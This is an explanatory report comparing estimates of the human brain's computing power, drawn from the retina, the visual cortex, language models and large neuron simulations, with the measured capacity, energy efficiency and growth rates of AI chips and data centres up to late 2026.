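The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, and a million of them, the ganglion cells, send fibres through the optic nerve to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose it because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did similar work. He treated each ganglion cell as a detector that reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. In millions of instructions per second (MIPS), that gives:

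100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied again:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small next to the other uncertainties. The biggest is the factor of 100,000, which compares the volumes of the brain and the retina. The brain has only about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12 instead. Carlsmith also considers mass, synapses and energy use, and gets factors from 10^3 to 10^6. With those factors, Moravec's retina figure implies anything from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

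Moravec's total allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without modelling any of them.

He also compared his result with the brain's memory. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. Computers had kept to about that ratio for decades, so the two estimates seemed to agree. The agreement is weak support, because by Moravec's own account customers maintained the ratio by choosing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. The ratio also has not lasted. Figures in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) put Japan's Earth Simulator at about 0.25 bytes of memory per FLOP/s in 2004 and the American El Capitan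 at about 0.003.

Neuroscientists have since trained deep neural networks to predict when retinal ganglion cells fire. Carlsmith estimates that running such networks for the whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the brain by the same factors gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Part of the gap may exist because the retina does more than Moravec counted. It also anticipates movement, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear and adapts to changes in lighting. But the networks may also use more computation than necessary, since they use at least 10^7 FLOP/s for each ganglion cell and nobody has shown that they need to be so large. Carlsmith is very unsure of the figures, which depend heavily on the size of the input image and on how a model of a few cells would scale to a million. He takes them as weak evidence that his range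 of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is too low. The retina is also not typical of the brain, since it is more specialised than most brain regions and changes less with experience.

### The visual cortex

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina, is easier to compare with modern software. Neural networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people can. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, such networks were also among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex.

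His example is EfficientNet-B2, a compact image classifier that needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that speed the network uses 10^10 FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of an H100's peak. Turning this into an estimate for the brain takes two more numbers. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes into this kind of classification. The other is how many times more computing power the network would need to be as good at it as a person. The estimate is then:

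10^10 FLOP/s × extra computing power needed ÷ share of the brain used

Nobody has measured either number. Carlsmith calls his own values "very made-up" and tries three combinations:

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used | Share of whole brain | Extra computing power | Result for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
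| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

The highest result is 30,000 times the lowest. The guess about extra computing power accounts for a factor of 100, the guess about the share of the visual cortex for a factor of about 30, and uncertainty about how many of the brain's neurons are in the visual cortex for the remaining factor of 10. The network's 10^9 FLOP per picture is the same in every row and is the only number that comes from a running program.

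The true values could also lie outside these ranges. The networks of 2020 misclassified altered pictures that would not fool a person, and they worked with smaller images than the eye supplies. They sorted images into 1,000 categories, and nobody knows how to count the categories a person can recognise. The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so it is unclear what "the share used for classification" means.

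To get a result well above 10^17, one has to assume that the classifier has only a thousandth of the computing power needed to match 1% of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive the eye's signals. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his range is not far too low.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, compared several narrow AI tasks with similar tasks in the brain. The comparisons suggested to him that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s. Like Carlsmith's table, his comparisons require a judgement about how much of the brain each task occupies.

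### Language models

Language models allow the same calculation for a much wider range of work. A model needs about two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token, and these are their active parameters. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At 50 tokens per second it needs:

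2 × 32×10^9 × 50 ≈ 3×10^12 FLOP/s

The model also has to compare each new token with the text before it, which adds to the total when the text is long. Even so, the figure is about a third of the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain and 0.3% of one H100's peak performance. It is also for a model writing more than ten times as fast as people talk. At the speed of speech, the model would need about 2×10^11 FLOP/s.

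This is good evidence about particular tasks. If the model translates a letter as well as a competent translator, then 3×10^12 FLOP/s and a trillion stored parameters are enough to translate letters. Counting neurons could not establish that, because it gives an estimate of computing power without showing that any program could use that power to do the task.

The evidence about the whole brain is much weaker. If the model's work corresponded to 1% of what a brain does, the brain estimate would be 3×10^14 FLOP/s; at 0.1%, it would be 3×10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody knows the right share, and the model's abilities don't correspond to those of any one part of the brain. It stores more facts than any person and can write programs, but it can't control a body, and its parameters don't change during a conversation.

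Speed also complicates the comparison, because many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens per second takes 200 seconds. If a person could answer the same question in two seconds, the model would need a hundred times the computing power, about 3×10^14 FLOP/s, to match that speed.

Counting arithmetic operations also understates the hardware needed. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill the memory of thirteen H100s. Writing 50 tokens per second for a single user requires reading 1.6×10^12 bytes per second, about half of what one H100 can read, but uses almost none of its arithmetic capacity. This imbalance between memory and arithmetic is more extreme in brain simulations.

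### Simulating neurons directly

Most large brain simulations use a very simple model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming spikes raise or lower the neuron's voltage, which otherwise drifts back to a resting value. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this computation takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond.

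*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) simulated 86 billion of these neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses. That is about half the lowest common estimate of the brain's synapses and a twentieth of the highest. The simulation used 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI. It ran 65 times slower than a brain when the neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired an average of 30 times a second.

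*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak for 64-bit arithmetic.

Other groups simulate fewer neurons in more detail. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Each neuron is a branching tree of many compartments, and the program tracks the voltage and the flow of charged atoms in each compartment. The simulation ran about 32 times slower than a living mouse's brain, according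 to Liarokapis (2025) in *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

The mouse simulation shows how much computation such detail requires. Feng and colleagues report that it ran at an estimated 7.3×10^15 FLOP/s. If that figure and the 32-fold slowdown describe the same run, one second of activity took about 2×10^17 FLOP, or 2.6×10^10 FLOP for each neuron. A human brain's 86 billion neurons would then need about 2×10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time. That is almost the same as the figure from Beniaguev and colleagues' network. Both figures estimate the computation needed to reproduce a cell's physics rather than to perform a mental task.

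Accounts of the work at Germany's Jülich Research Centre mix simulations that ran with ones that researchers only planned, so they need more care. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) from Jülich and partner institutions simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, about 15 times slower than real time. Their largest network had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses and ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

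For anything larger, the team relied on dry runs. Four processes on a single node each built their share of a huge network, as if thousands of others were building the rest. The team measured how much time and memory this took, but did not simulate any neurons firing. From the results, they estimated that all of Leonardo could hold about a tenth of the connections in the human cortex. They also projected that JUPITER, a newer and more powerful machine at Jülich, could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the whole cortex. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had demonstrated a network of this size could run on JUPITER, but the paper only projects this.

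### Why memory and communication run out first

These simulations require a modest amount of arithmetic. At 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond each, 86 billion simple neurons require 3×10^14 to 3×10^15 FLOP per simulated second. At 7 spikes a second, 47.8 trillion synapses receive about 3×10^14 spikes, and adding up each one takes another FLOP or two. The machine that Lu and colleagues used has a peak of 1.3×10^17 FLOP/s, so it could have performed 8×10^18 FLOP in 65 seconds. By this count, that is more than a thousand times what the model required for one simulated second.

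The count is low partly because synapses need no computation between spikes, as Carlsmith's estimates assume. Each neuron has one running total for each of four types of synapse. An arriving spike adds to the total for its type, which then fades. This method requires all synapses of one type to fade at the same rate and their strengths to stay fixed. Synapses that learned might need more frequent updates.

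Lu and colleagues report that memory size limited how many neurons each GPU could simulate. The GPUs held 224 terabytes in total, less than five bytes for each synapse. The full model of Feng and colleagues needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory.

Feng and colleagues avoided part of this problem with a program that can regenerate a neuron's connections from a random seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test that simulated less than 1% of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. Regenerating connections works only because they are random and never change, so a network that had learned something would have to store what it had learned.

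Reading the memory is slow as well. When a neuron fires, the program has to look up all the cells it connects to, which are scattered through memory, and do only an addition or two for each. An H100 can perform about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. A synapse takes up several bytes and needs only one or two FLOP, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time. Lu and colleagues' GPUs each ran at 2 to 3 billion FLOP/s, about 0.03% of their peak, while adding up arriving spikes. Operators of language models can use each read from memory to serve many users at once, which isn't possible when simulating a single brain.

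The links between nodes cause further delays. Neurons on one node connect to neurons on thousands of others, so each spike has to reach many nodes, though it carries very little information. Feng and colleagues measured an average message of 357 bytes, but supercomputer links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Since 357-byte messages would use only about 4% of a link's capacity, their program bundles spikes that are heading the same way. It also sends some spikes before the simulation needs them, which is possible because signals in a real brain take time to travel.

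The brain's wiring makes simulation harder. Lu and colleagues compared a network with realistic wiring to an artificial one in which each region connected to only two neighbours. Both had the same number of neurons and the same number of synapses per neuron, but the artificial network ran much faster.

### What a full simulation would need

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed to simulate brains at two levels of detail. The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. At both levels, a single modern GPU could simulate the brain of a roundworm or a fruit fly, and a fairly small cluster could simulate a mouse brain. A human brain would need a cluster on the scale of xAI's Colossus, whose original 100,000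 H100s had a peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s.

An estimate based on memory leads to about the same conclusion. Colossus's 100,000 H100s hold 8×10^15 bytes, which is 8 to 80 bytes for each synapse in a human brain. The more complex model would need a machine close to that size. Both estimates assume that the links between chips do not slow the simulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues warn may not be true. They conclude that memory capacity and these links, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

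Their compute estimates assume that the program updates every neuron and synapse at each time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude, even for the more complex model. The reduction is smaller in dense networks that fire a lot, because keeping track of so many separate events also takes computation. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built for this event-driven style of computing, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about 1% of a human brain's neurons and at most about 0.1% of its synapses.

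Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, reach a similar conclusion about hardware from the Digital Twin Brain simulation. They estimate that it had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine, which performs 10^18 FLOP/s. The largest supercomputers are therefore roughly big enough to simulate every synapse with a simple model. Adding learning and realistic dendrites would require more computation, though Wang and Aimone say they can only guess how much, and neurons could then take more computation to simulate than synapses.

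They also want simulations to run much faster than real time, because learning and many brain disorders develop over weeks or months. Current simulations are far too slow for this. At 65 times slower than real time, simulating a human upbringing of 10^9 seconds would take about 2,000 years.

### Why brain-sized networks do not act like brains

Simulating the right number of neurons does not seem to be enough to produce intelligence. A survey by Lu and colleagues lists a 2012 IBM simulation with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, but neither it nor any of its larger successors has held a conversation or solved a problem.

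The most important reason is that nobody knows which neurons to connect or how strong to make each synapse. Lu and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how strongly each block of tissue connects to every other, but the blocks were 3 millimetres wide, and one block of cortex contained about 800,000 model neurons. They chose the connections between individual neurons at random, within the limits set by those estimates. Feng and colleagues also drew their synapse strengths at random, and they left out learning because biologists don't know enough about it to model it across a whole brain.

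Similarly, a trillion-parameter language model filled with random numbers performs the same number of FLOP per token as a trained one, but writes gibberish. Brain simulations involve no comparable training, so their failure to do anything clever is not evidence against the threshold hypothesis. They do show that running a network of the brain's size, at any speed, is not enough to produce clever behavior without the information that a brain gets from evolution and experience.

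Lu and colleagues tested their model on a task. A volunteer in a scanner looked at 18 emotional pictures and rated each one from 0 to 10. The researchers tuned the model to the volunteer's scans and used the recorded activity of three brain regions, including the primary visual cortex, to drive the same regions in the model. Activity across the rest of the simulated cortex matched the real scans fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.75. The researchers also fitted a formula linking the volunteer's real brain activity to the ratings. When they applied it to the simulated activity, the predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual ones. However, the model never received the pictures, only activity from a brain that had already processed them, and the separate formula produced the ratings.

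Much smaller simulations that use an animal's real wiring have produced more recognisable brain function on one chip than randomly wired simulations have on thousands. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the roundworm's mapped connections reproduce some of its behaviours, and that whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce the known activity of some of its circuits. A simulation of the fly's brain fits on one GPU.

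Tangermann quotes Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, as saying that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". This is close to the threshold hypothesis, but in that remark Diesmann doesn't name a task that a large simulated network can do and a small one can't. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex was more cautious, saying in the same article that researchers can build simulations as large as a brain but can't simulate the brain itself.

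Getting the missing information will be hard. Mapping the connections in a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would require images with about 10^21 points. Software can trace most of the cells in such images, but people still have to correct its mistakes. In a well-studied cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, they have fully checked only about 2% of the roughly 100,000 neurons. Even a perfect map would leave out much of what determines how strong each synapse is and how each cell responds. Recordings of living brains could fill some of those gaps, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

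Researchers can also train a model on brain recordings instead of building it cell by cell. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes one such project, which plans to spend five years collecting the data. It is still unclear whether the result will be feasible or useful.

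## Measured computing power of AI hardware, and how fast it grows

Makers publish the peak speed of their AI chips, and analysts can estimate how many chips exist to within about a factor of two. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a hundred million, so they account for nearly all the uncertainty in a comparison.

### One chip, one supercomputer, one data centre

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. The next generation's main chip, the B200, is about 2.5 times as fast at the same precision, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI hardware. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9×10^15 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers.

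Nvidia started shipping the generation after that, Rubin, in 2026. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts a Rubin chip at about 5×10^16 FLOP/s, fifty times the H100's 16-bit figure. Most of that difference comes from Nvidia quoting the Rubin figure for 4-bit numbers and as a "sparse" peak, which includes multiplications the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for synapses, but nobody has shown that 4-bit numbers would be.

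The fastest public supercomputer is LineShine in Shenzhen, which Feng and colleagues used for their brain simulation. TOP500 (2026) ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In June 2026, it measured LineShine at 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s, about 80% of the machine's theoretical peak.

The biggest known AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is about 700 times LineShine's score, though on much shorter numbers. Several companies share the site, so its whole capacity may not be used for one model.

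### Counting the world's AI chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from money. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute estimates its sales:

1. Take the revenue from AI computing products that Nvidia reports each quarter. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it was $102.3 billion.
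2. Divide the revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives told investors about the mix.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which for an H100 or the similar H200 was about $28,000 in 2024.

Epoch AI converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip model's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's and multiplying by the number sold. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

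Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good check on the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million H100-generation chips and three million B200-generation chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for the older generation and 15% too low for the newer one.

Other makers disclose less. Google buys its chips through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue. It then divides that spending by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon, which has disclosed some volumes but not its full sales.

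Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. For April to June 2024, the estimate for H100s and H200s is 650,000, with an interval of 550,000 to 760,000. The count includes chips that owners have retired, which makes it slightly too high, and chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on. It omits smaller makers, which makes it too low.

Electricity capacity offers a separate check on estimates of an individual company's computing power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, using the power that each type of server needs. A calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on computing and the rental price of chips gives 1.64 million.

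### From chips to brain-equivalents

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, that makes:

15×10^6 × 10^15 = 1.5×10^22 FLOP/s

Computing power of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s is equivalent to 1.5 billion brains if one brain is estimated at 10^13 FLOP/s, 15 million at 10^15, 150,000 at 10^17 and 15 at 10^21. These brain counts would double with 8-bit arithmetic.

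Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) raises the January total to about 20 million for chips sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, which was 65.5% of the total, so all makers sold about 4.5 million. Quarterly sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter. If that growth continued, makers sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, which brings the stock to roughly 40 million.

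Google's chips give some support to this extrapolation. They made up about 22% of sales in late 2025. At the same share, 1.9 million of the nine million chips extrapolated for the third quarter of 2026 would be Google's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million.

| Hardware | FLOP/s | Brains at 10^13 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 | Brains at 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
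| One H100 (16-bit) | 10^15 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| One B200 (16-bit) | 2.5×10^15 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.0000025 |
| LineShine (64-bit) | 2.2×10^18 | 220,000 | 2,200 | 22 | 0.002 |
| Colossus 2 (16-bit) | 1.5×10^21 | 150 million | 1.5 million | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| World stock, January 2026 count (16-bit) | 1.5×10^22 | 1.5 billion | 15 million | 150,000 | 15 |
| World stock, September 2026, extrapolated (16-bit) | 4×10^22 | 4 billion | 40 million | 400,000 | 40 |

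The world's AI chips equal the brains of about half of humanity at the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, and forty people at the highest. The difference matters a great deal for a hardware overhang. If software could do a person's work on 10^15 FLOP/s, existing chips would have enough arithmetic capacity for 40 million copies, but only for forty if it needed 10^21 FLOP/s.

A single site can now reach even 10^21 FLOP/s, which none could at the start of 2026. A lack of computing power therefore no longer explains why nobody can run a program that does everything a brain does, unless running one takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. This conclusion doesn't cover the computation needed to train such a program.

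Comparing memory instead of computing speed gives a much smaller number of brains. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 15 million of them hold 1.2×10^18 bytes. At one byte per synapse, that is enough for only 1,200 to 12,000 human brains, whereas the same chips match the computing speed of 15 million brains if each brain performs 10^15 operations per second. Copies of one AI system can share a single set of stored weights, so the memory limit is less severe for them. But if each copy learned different things, as people do, each would need at least some memory of its own.

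### Two other counts from 2026

Sharma reaches a similar total without counting chips. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 4.7×10^10 watts. Sharma divides this by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overheads, assumes that AI accounts for 5% to 30% of the rest, and multiplies by 10^12 FLOP per joule:

4.7×10^10 ÷ 1.3 × (0.05 to 0.30) × 10^12 ≈ 1.8×10^21 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s

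Epoch AI's figures fall inside this range. The stock tripled during 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so it was a little under 7 million at the end of 2024, or about 7×10^21 FLOP/s. This agreement is useful because Sharma's estimate starts from electricity and Epoch AI's from sales. However, Sharma's range is wide, mostly because the share of electricity that goes to AI is a guess.

The conversion to brain-equivalents is less precise. Using 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, Sharma reports about 10^5 to 10^7 brain-equivalents for 2024, but combining the extremes of the total computing power and per-brain ranges gives 18,000 to 11 million. Sharma describes 10^12 FLOP per joule as a cautious figure for real workloads, but at 16-bit precision it is close to the peak efficiency of a B200 system and above that of an H100 system.

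Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates how many digital minds there could be in the coming decades. By a digital mind he means an AI system with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, whether or not it is conscious. He makes one estimate from the likely demand for such systems and another from the likely supply of chips. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his 95% interval spans several orders of magnitude.

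Shiller does not count in brain-equivalents. If one model on one group of chips held conversations as a hundred virtual friends, he would count a hundred minds. He expects demand to limit the number of minds more than computing power does. Present hardware fits that view. Kimi K2.5 needs about 3×10^12 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second, so the 40 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2026 could run more than a billion such conversations at once, even at a tenth of their peak speed.

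### Growth rates

"Computing power is growing" can refer to different trends. Chips are improving, each dollar buys more computation, companies are building larger machines, and developers are using a larger share of those machines for a single training run.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 1.34× | 2.4 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
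| Performance per chip, leading AI supercomputers | about 1.6× | 18 months |
| Number of chips, leading AI supercomputers | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Hardware cost, leading AI supercomputers | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Power demand, leading AI supercomputers | 2.0× | 12 months |
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
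| Compute per frontier training run | 5× | 5 months |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the figures for watts, hardware cost and power demand. The growth in the number of chips comes from *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a summary of the same study in the newsletter Superintelligence. Total performance grew 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by the growth in the number of chips gives about 1.6-fold a year for each chip.

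Better chips explain less than half of the growth in computing power sold. Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, while the biggest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Together, these rates match the observed growth of about 2.5 times a year (1.49 × 1.7). The gains in performance per dollar have been uneven. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to the B200's generation.

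At an average H100 price of $25,000, hardware that matches the computing power of one brain costs $250 at the lowest estimate (10^13 operations per second), $25,000 at 10^15 and $25 billion at the highest estimate (10^21). If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, the price of a given amount of computing power takes 46 years to fall by a factor of 10^8, the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates.

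Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in sales because the average includes 2023, when sales rose about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin chips are sold in large numbers.

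So far the stock is slightly ahead of one well-known projection. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 with a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, it would reach about 34 million in September 2026.

The computing power of single sites has grown at least as fast. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. The largest planned site on its list, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Growth from Colossus 2's present size to Hyperion's planned size would mean doubling about every eleven months, which is slower than before, though companies may be planning larger, unannounced sites.

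Training compute has grown fastest, because developers have used better chips, more of them at once, and longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, and that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. At a third of peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat that run in about twelve days, and the whole January 2026 stock of AI hardware could do it in 28 hours.

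### Why moving data has not kept up

Arithmetic is easier to scale than data movement. Arithmetic units cover the surface of a chip, so shrinking the transistors makes room for many more units. Most connections to memory run along the chip's edges, which do not get longer when transistors shrink. Sending a bit down a wire also takes energy roughly in proportion to the wire's length, and the distance to a memory chip or another rack hardly changes from one hardware generation to the next. Links between racks need cables, switches and often optical equipment, so every increase in bandwidth costs money.

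Chipmakers partly solve the problem by placing stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, holding 141 gigabytes instead of 80 and transferring 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. According to Epoch AI, this kind of memory costs roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte and adds thousands of dollars to the price of a chip.

Within single chips, memory bandwidth has nearly kept pace with arithmetic since the H100, after a long period of falling further behind. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 8 terabytes per second, 2.4 times the H100's figure, while its arithmetic at equal precision is 2.5 times as fast. Sharma lists Rubin at 22 terabytes per second, 2.75 times the B200's figure, and its sparse 4-bit peak is about 2.8 times the B200's.

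Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Counts of FLOP/s alone may therefore understate how fast the capacity to run models is growing.

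Scientific supercomputers have made less progress. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranks machines on a second test, in which the program uses each number it fetches from memory only a few times. LineShine leads with 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s, 1% of its score on the main test. Fugaku, from 2020, is still third with 1.6×10^16. LineShine is about five times as fast as Fugaku on the main test, but only 1.4 times as fast on this one.

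Feng and colleagues' brain simulation ran on LineShine at almost the same speed as this second test. At that speed, LineShine has the computing power of 22 brains rather than 2,200, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

### Energy: chips against 20 watts

Dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its watts gives the number of operations it performs per joule. With its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, by Epoch AI's figures, and a B200 about 2,090. At 16 bits, the H100 therefore peaks at 7×10^11 FLOP per joule and the B200 at 1.2×10^12. The brain uses 20 watts, but its FLOP per joule depends on which estimate one accepts:

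| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP per joule | Brain's efficiency relative to a B200 system | Power B200s need to match one brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5×10^11 | 0.4 times | 8 watts |
| 10^15 | 5×10^13 | 40 times | 830 watts |
| 10^17 | 5×10^15 | 4,000 times | 83 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 5×10^19 | 40 million times | 830 megawatts |

The common claim that the brain is far more efficient than any computer rests on an estimate of the brain's computing power, not a measurement. Sharma writes that a decade of hardware progress "has not changed this ranking", but that is true only because he assumes the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. If it performs 10^13, a B200 is more efficient. In practice, chips do somewhat worse than these figures, because they rarely run at their peak and their buildings need cooling.

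If efficiency keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, chips will close a 40-fold gap in about 13 years and a 4,000-fold gap in about 28. Progress in the newest chips is hard to judge from their peak 4-bit performance, because estimates for the B200 differ. Sharma gives 4×10^13 sparse operations per joule for the B200 and 2.5×10^13 for Rubin, and concludes that Rubin chips are not strictly more efficient. But doubling SemiAnalysis' figure for the B200 to account for sparsity, then dividing by the chip's roughly 1,000 watts, gives 1.8×10^13, which would make Rubin more efficient.

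The world's eight billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts. AI computing uses tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### What could slow the growth

Power is the most visible limit on the size of a single site. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, the first Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts and had hardware worth about $7 billion. If the power demand of the largest machine continued to double every year, it would approach 10 gigawatts by March 2030. That is similar to the demand of all the AI chips in the January 2026 count, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts at over 10 gigawatts. Companies are still building quickly, taking about two years to complete a gigawatt-scale data centre.

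The supply of chips is a tighter limit. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. By May, rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. Production of a single design can still rise quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google's chips that Broadcom shipped rose about 65%, and their total computing power doubled.

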